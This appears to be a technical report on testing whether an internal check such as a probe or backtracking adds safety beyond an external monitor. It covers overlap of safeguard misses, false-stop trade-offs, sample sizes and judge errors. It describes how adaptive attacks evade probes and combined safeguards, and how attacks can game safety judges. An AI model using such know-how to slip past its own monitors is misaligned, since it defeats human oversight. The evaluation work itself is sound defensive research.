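$$c = u + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)(1-m)}{m}}$$

In the example this is $c = 0.2 + 1.2\rho$, so a correlation of about 0.58 is enough to leave 90 violations. Overlap matters more when the monitor is good. If the monitor missed only 1% of violations, a correlation of 0.2 would mean the internal check caught almost none of those.

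### How much safeguards overlap

Few studies report how often two safeguards miss the same violations. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, reports this for safeguards that approve or block an agent's actions. The test set included 560 actions that a safeguard should block. Some safeguards were language models that judged each proposed action, and one was a set of 174 rules that looked for patterns in the text.

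Claude Opus, acting as one of the judges, missed 59 of the 560. The last column is calculated from Yang's counts of joint misses.

| Safeguard added to Claude Opus | Miss rate on all 560 actions | Missed among the 59 that Opus missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% | 49 (83%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 29 (49%) |
| Pattern-matching rules | 13.4% | 7 (12%) |

Haiku is more accurate than the rules, but it would catch only 30 of Opus's misses, while the rules would catch 52. The rules miss about the same share of actions whether or not Opus missed them, as expected if the errors were independent. Because there were so few joint misses, Yang concludes only that the test detected no overlap beyond chance.

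Yang also tested improved rules, which lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting a request for human review as a miss). But of the actions that groups of three language-model judges had missed, the improved rules caught exactly the same ones as the old rules. A developer who reported only the 20% drop in the rules' miss rate would have left out that it made no difference to the whole system.

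The rules did less well on risky code snippets from another team, where every safeguard missed most cases. On these snippets, the rules' misses were only about halfway between fully overlapping with the judges' misses and being independent of them.

None of these safeguards is an internal check. A model that backtracks and most external monitors are both language models, so their misses might overlap about as much as the judges' misses did. A probe's misses might overlap less, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe ranked attacks differently than their external classifiers did. Some of the overlap between Yang's judges arose because certain actions were hard for every judge, but estimates of that share ranged from 32% to 62%. The cause of the overlap doesn't change how much safety a check adds.

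### What else the same false stops could buy

An internal check also stops some harmless responses. If the monitor stops a share $f$ of harmless responses and the internal check stops a share $g$ of the rest, then

$$\text{added false stops} = (1-v)(1-f)\,g$$

as a share of all requests. Suppose the 1,000 violating drafts came from a million requests and both $f$ and $g$ are 0.1%. The internal check then stops about 1,000 more harmless responses. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, it catches 80 more violations, at a cost of 12.5 false stops each. If it catches only 10, each costs 100.

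The operator could instead accept 1,000 false stops from another change, such as lowering the score at which the monitor blocks a response or adding a second external monitor. In the table below, the figure for the lower blocking score is invented, and the second monitor is about as useful as Haiku was to Opus.

| Use of about 1,000 extra false stops | Violations delivered, of the original 100 |
|---|---|
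| Internal check, independent errors | 20 |
| Second monitor that misses half of what the first misses | 50 |
| Stricter threshold on the existing monitor | 70 |
| Internal check, heavily overlapping errors | 90 |

The internal check is the better choice when $m\,c < m'$, where $m'$ is the monitor's miss rate at the stricter threshold. In this example, $m'$ is 7%, while $m\,c$ is 2% or 9%. An internal check may still be worth having at a similar miss rate if it needs much less computation, as a probe does.

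Adding more external monitors soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes for $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

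The last four judges added only about 0.2 of a vote. The majority vote was no more accurate than the best single judge, except by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset. A safety system that blocks whenever any monitor flags a violation, rather than by majority vote, also needs monitors that miss different violations.

It is unclear how much an operator gains by choosing monitors from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agree more often on wrong answers if they share a developer or an architecture, or if both are accurate. But in Yang's tests, a DeepSeek judge overlapped with judges from other companies about as much as the Claude judges overlapped with one another.

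Cunningham and colleagues made the closest comparison between an internal reading and a second external monitor. They found that adding their probe to a classifier stopped more attacks than adding a smaller classifier did. They set each combination to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, so false stops were equal. They chose the weight for each score using the same attacks on which they reported the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the combination with the probe. The attacks came from people who hadn't been trying to defeat these combinations, so the comparison doesn't show which would stop more attacks from someone who was.

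### How many violations a test needs

The precision of $c$ depends on the number of violations the monitor missed, not on the total number of drafts. If the internal check catches 10 of 100 such violations, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is roughly 5% to 17%. This rules out the 80% that independence would predict, but the check would still be about three times as useful at the top of the interval as at the bottom.

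Testing a better monitor requires more violating drafts. To collect 100 misses, a tester needs about $100/m$ violating drafts, where $m$ is the monitor's miss rate. That is 1,000 drafts for a monitor that misses 10% and 10,000 for one that misses 1%. If one request in 1,000 leads to a violating draft, collecting 10,000 from ordinary traffic would take ten million requests. Most testers will therefore need to use prompts that are likely to cause violations, then weight the results by how common each kind of violation is in real use.

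Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment had too few misses to show whether adding six other safeguards to a guard model helped. They protected a small model, Vicuna-7B, with all seven safeguards, which included two probes. Under an automated attack, the guard model alone let through 9 of 300 attempts, and all seven safeguards together let through 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

Repeated attempts at the same request provide less information than attempts at different requests. In the same experiment, the choice of harmful request accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attack succeeded. If a tester collects 100 misses as ten attempts at each of ten requests, and outcomes for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, Kohli's formula gives a rough estimate that the sample provides as much information as about $100/(1 + 9 \times 0.5) \approx 18$ independent misses.

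Measuring the rate of false stops also requires a large sample. If the check wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless conversations, a tester has to run 100,000 of them to observe about 100 false stops.

### Drafts and comparison arms

The test should start with on-policy drafts sampled from the deployed model at its usual settings. Inserted text can make an internal check look much better than it is. Supervised training with reset tokens taught Llama to recover from most inserted openings, but rarely from openings it generated itself. The same problem affects models' ratings of their own code, and Khullar and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on another model's patches may not reach its intended recall in use.

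The tester also has to confirm which model wrote each draft. In Yang's study, a version of Claude Opus other than the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, only a log field showed the change. The substitute judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one dataset and 32% in another, so comparing the datasets would partly have meant comparing two models.

With the drafts settled, the tester compares four arms:

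| Arm | Delivered violations, as a share of requests | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither check | $v$ | 1,000 |
| Internal check alone | $v\,u$ | 200 |
| Monitor alone | $v\,m$ | 100 |
| Both checks | $v\,m\,c$ | 20 or 90 |

The added safety is the difference between the last two rows. A tester who found little added safety would need the internal-only arm to tell whether the internal check was weak or was catching the same violations as the monitor.

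The arm with neither check can also show whether two checks fail together because they catch the same attacks or because they catch nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all their safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, and two of them, a text filter and a probe on an early layer, had perfectly correlated failures. The unprotected model gave exactly the same responses, because neither safeguard had blocked a single prompt.

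For a probe or a yes-or-no verdict, one set of saved drafts is enough, because the tester can apply either check, both or neither to the same text. Backtracking changes what the model writes next, so the tester needs separate runs with and without it. The same prompts and settings don't guarantee the same drafts. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of responses changed when they reran prompts at zero temperature, apparently because of how the software had grouped the prompts for processing.

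The arms without the internal check should use the same trained model with the check switched off, not the original model, because training can change the drafts as well as add a check. When Sel and colleagues tested RLBF, they blocked the deletion signal in the trained model and found that backtracking reduced attack success by 17 points. Comparing the trained model with the original would have attributed a 23-point reduction to backtracking.

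The experiment had no external monitor, so even the 17 points don't measure added safety in the sense used here. With backtracking blocked, 18% of requests ended in a violation. If a monitor had missed a tenth of those, 1.8% of requests would have ended in a delivered violation, so backtracking could have added at most 1.8 points.

### Matching false stops

A check can catch more violations just by being stricter. In Yang's study, Sonnet 5 as a judge missed 95 of 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. In a later run, Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 dangerous actions but raised 76 false alarms. Counting only misses would make Sonnet 4.6 look much better at recognising danger. A judge's strictness can also depend on the test conditions. An older set of verdicts, also recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms.

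For a fair comparison, the tester can measure how many harmless responses the two checks stop together, then tighten the threshold of the monitor-only arm until it stops as many. A tester comparing several internal checks can adjust most of them too, for example by changing a probe's threshold or lowering the probability of a reset or deletion token.

The tester should choose these settings on one set of harmless conversations and report the false stops on another, ideally from the operator's own traffic. Checks with equal false-stop rates on general chats may differ widely on other topics. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, though all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. An operator whose users are mostly chemistry students would need to match the rates on chemistry questions.

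Measuring the combined system's false-stop rate also requires running the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and at least one safeguard caused a refusal on 60 of them. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or how the model generates its response, so they can cause refusals in combination.

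### Attacking the whole system

A fixed set of attacks measures how well a check stops attackers who don't know about it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the probe on a middle layer of Vicuna blocked 89% of plain harmful requests, but none of the 100 prompts from a search designed to find wording the probe would accept.

Testers need to develop attacks against both checks at once. If they develop attacks only against the monitor and reuse them on the combined system, the attacks won't be designed to evade the internal check, and the measured $c$ will probably be too low. If the attacks target only the internal check, the monitor may stop nearly all of them and make the internal check look unnecessary.

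The tester also can't work out the combined result from attacks on each safeguard alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed left out the guard model, attacked the other six safeguards separately, and found that 47% of harmful requests got past every one. When they attacked the six as one system, 57% of attempts succeeded. The strongest of the six alone had let through 65%, so combining them gave less than half the improvement expected from the separate tests. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger safeguard did alone.

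A tester therefore needs two kinds of result. Giving both checks the same prompts and drafts shows how much their misses overlap, which $c$ measures. Attacking the monitor-only system and the combined system separately, with the same effort, shows how much harder the internal check makes it for a determined attacker to succeed.

An adaptive attack may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the defence. Sel and colleagues tested RLBF against Zhang and colleagues' adaptive version of GCG, which also tried to suppress the deletion signal. It succeeded as often as ordinary GCG, 4.7% of the time on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the paper reported how often the search suppressed the signal. When the researchers blocked the signal themselves in a similar model, attack success rose sharply, so the search may simply have failed to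 suppress it.

Testers should use more than one kind of attack and repeat each search. The guard model on Vicuna let through 3% of attempts from the main search but 19% from an attack in which another model rewrote its own prompts, even though that attack had only a thirtieth of the budget. On Llama-2, the first two runs of the main search suggested that no two safeguards failed together more often than two attacks on the unprotected model succeeded together. A third run made the comparison too unstable to support that conclusion.

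### Labels and delivered harm

Labelling errors can distort the results most among the drafts counted as the monitor's misses. Suppose an automatic judge labels 1,000 drafts as violations, but 50 of them are harmless and the monitor correctly passes those 50. If the monitor also misses 1% of the 950 real violations, it passes about 10 more. The tester then counts about 60 misses, of which 50 are labelling mistakes. An internal check that made no errors would flag the 10 real violations and pass the 50 harmless drafts, so it would seem to miss 83% of the 60.

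*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such mistakes are common under attack. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had already called harmful, and by the paper's counts they agreed on only 1,437. (The percentages printed beside these counts seem to be swapped.) On a balanced sample, four widely used safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Some attacks make this worse by using a judge's score to guide their search, or by sampling until a judge calls a response harmful. They can then find responses that the judge wrongly calls harmful instead of ones that are harmful.

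Judges can also make attacks look less successful than they are. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's hand-labelled sample, which they weighted towards difficult cases, the automatic judge labelled as harmful only 69% of the responses that a person called harmful. The judge also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly from the most successful attack. Counting those refusals as safe would have lowered that attack's measured success by 7 to 9 points against most safeguards.

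The judge that scores the responses should have no part in training the internal check, guiding the attacks or monitoring the responses. If the judge and the monitor miss the same violations, the test won't count them. Human reviewers should check every apparent violation that the judge flagged but the monitor passed, and a random sample of the drafts that both labeled safe. The reviewers shouldn't know which arm of the test a response came from.

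Finally, the test has to count the harm that reached someone. Cunningham and colleagues treated an attack as stopped if a classifier flagged it at any point in the response, and noted that this may understate attack success. For a streamed response, a tester can instead score the text that left the system before the stop, with the same buffer the operator would use in deployment. For an agent, the tester can list the messages it sent, the files it changed and the other actions it completed before the stop.

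Research in robotics suggests that counting alarms can be a poor way to measure the safety a monitor adds. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail. The monitors passed 61 of 75 assessments based on five measures of detection and timing. But none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test setting showed a benefit from acting on the alarms compared with never intervening. The result depended partly on what the robot did after an alarm, just as the value of a deletion signal depends on what the model writes next.

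The tester should also decide beforehand how to count a request for human review. GPT-5.5, another of Yang's judges, asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If those requests count as catches, it missed 6 of the 59 actions that Opus missed. If they don't, it missed 27 of 61, because Opus's own two requests for review also become misses. Where nobody is available to review an action, the software will either carry it out or drop it after a while, and the test should treat the action the same way.
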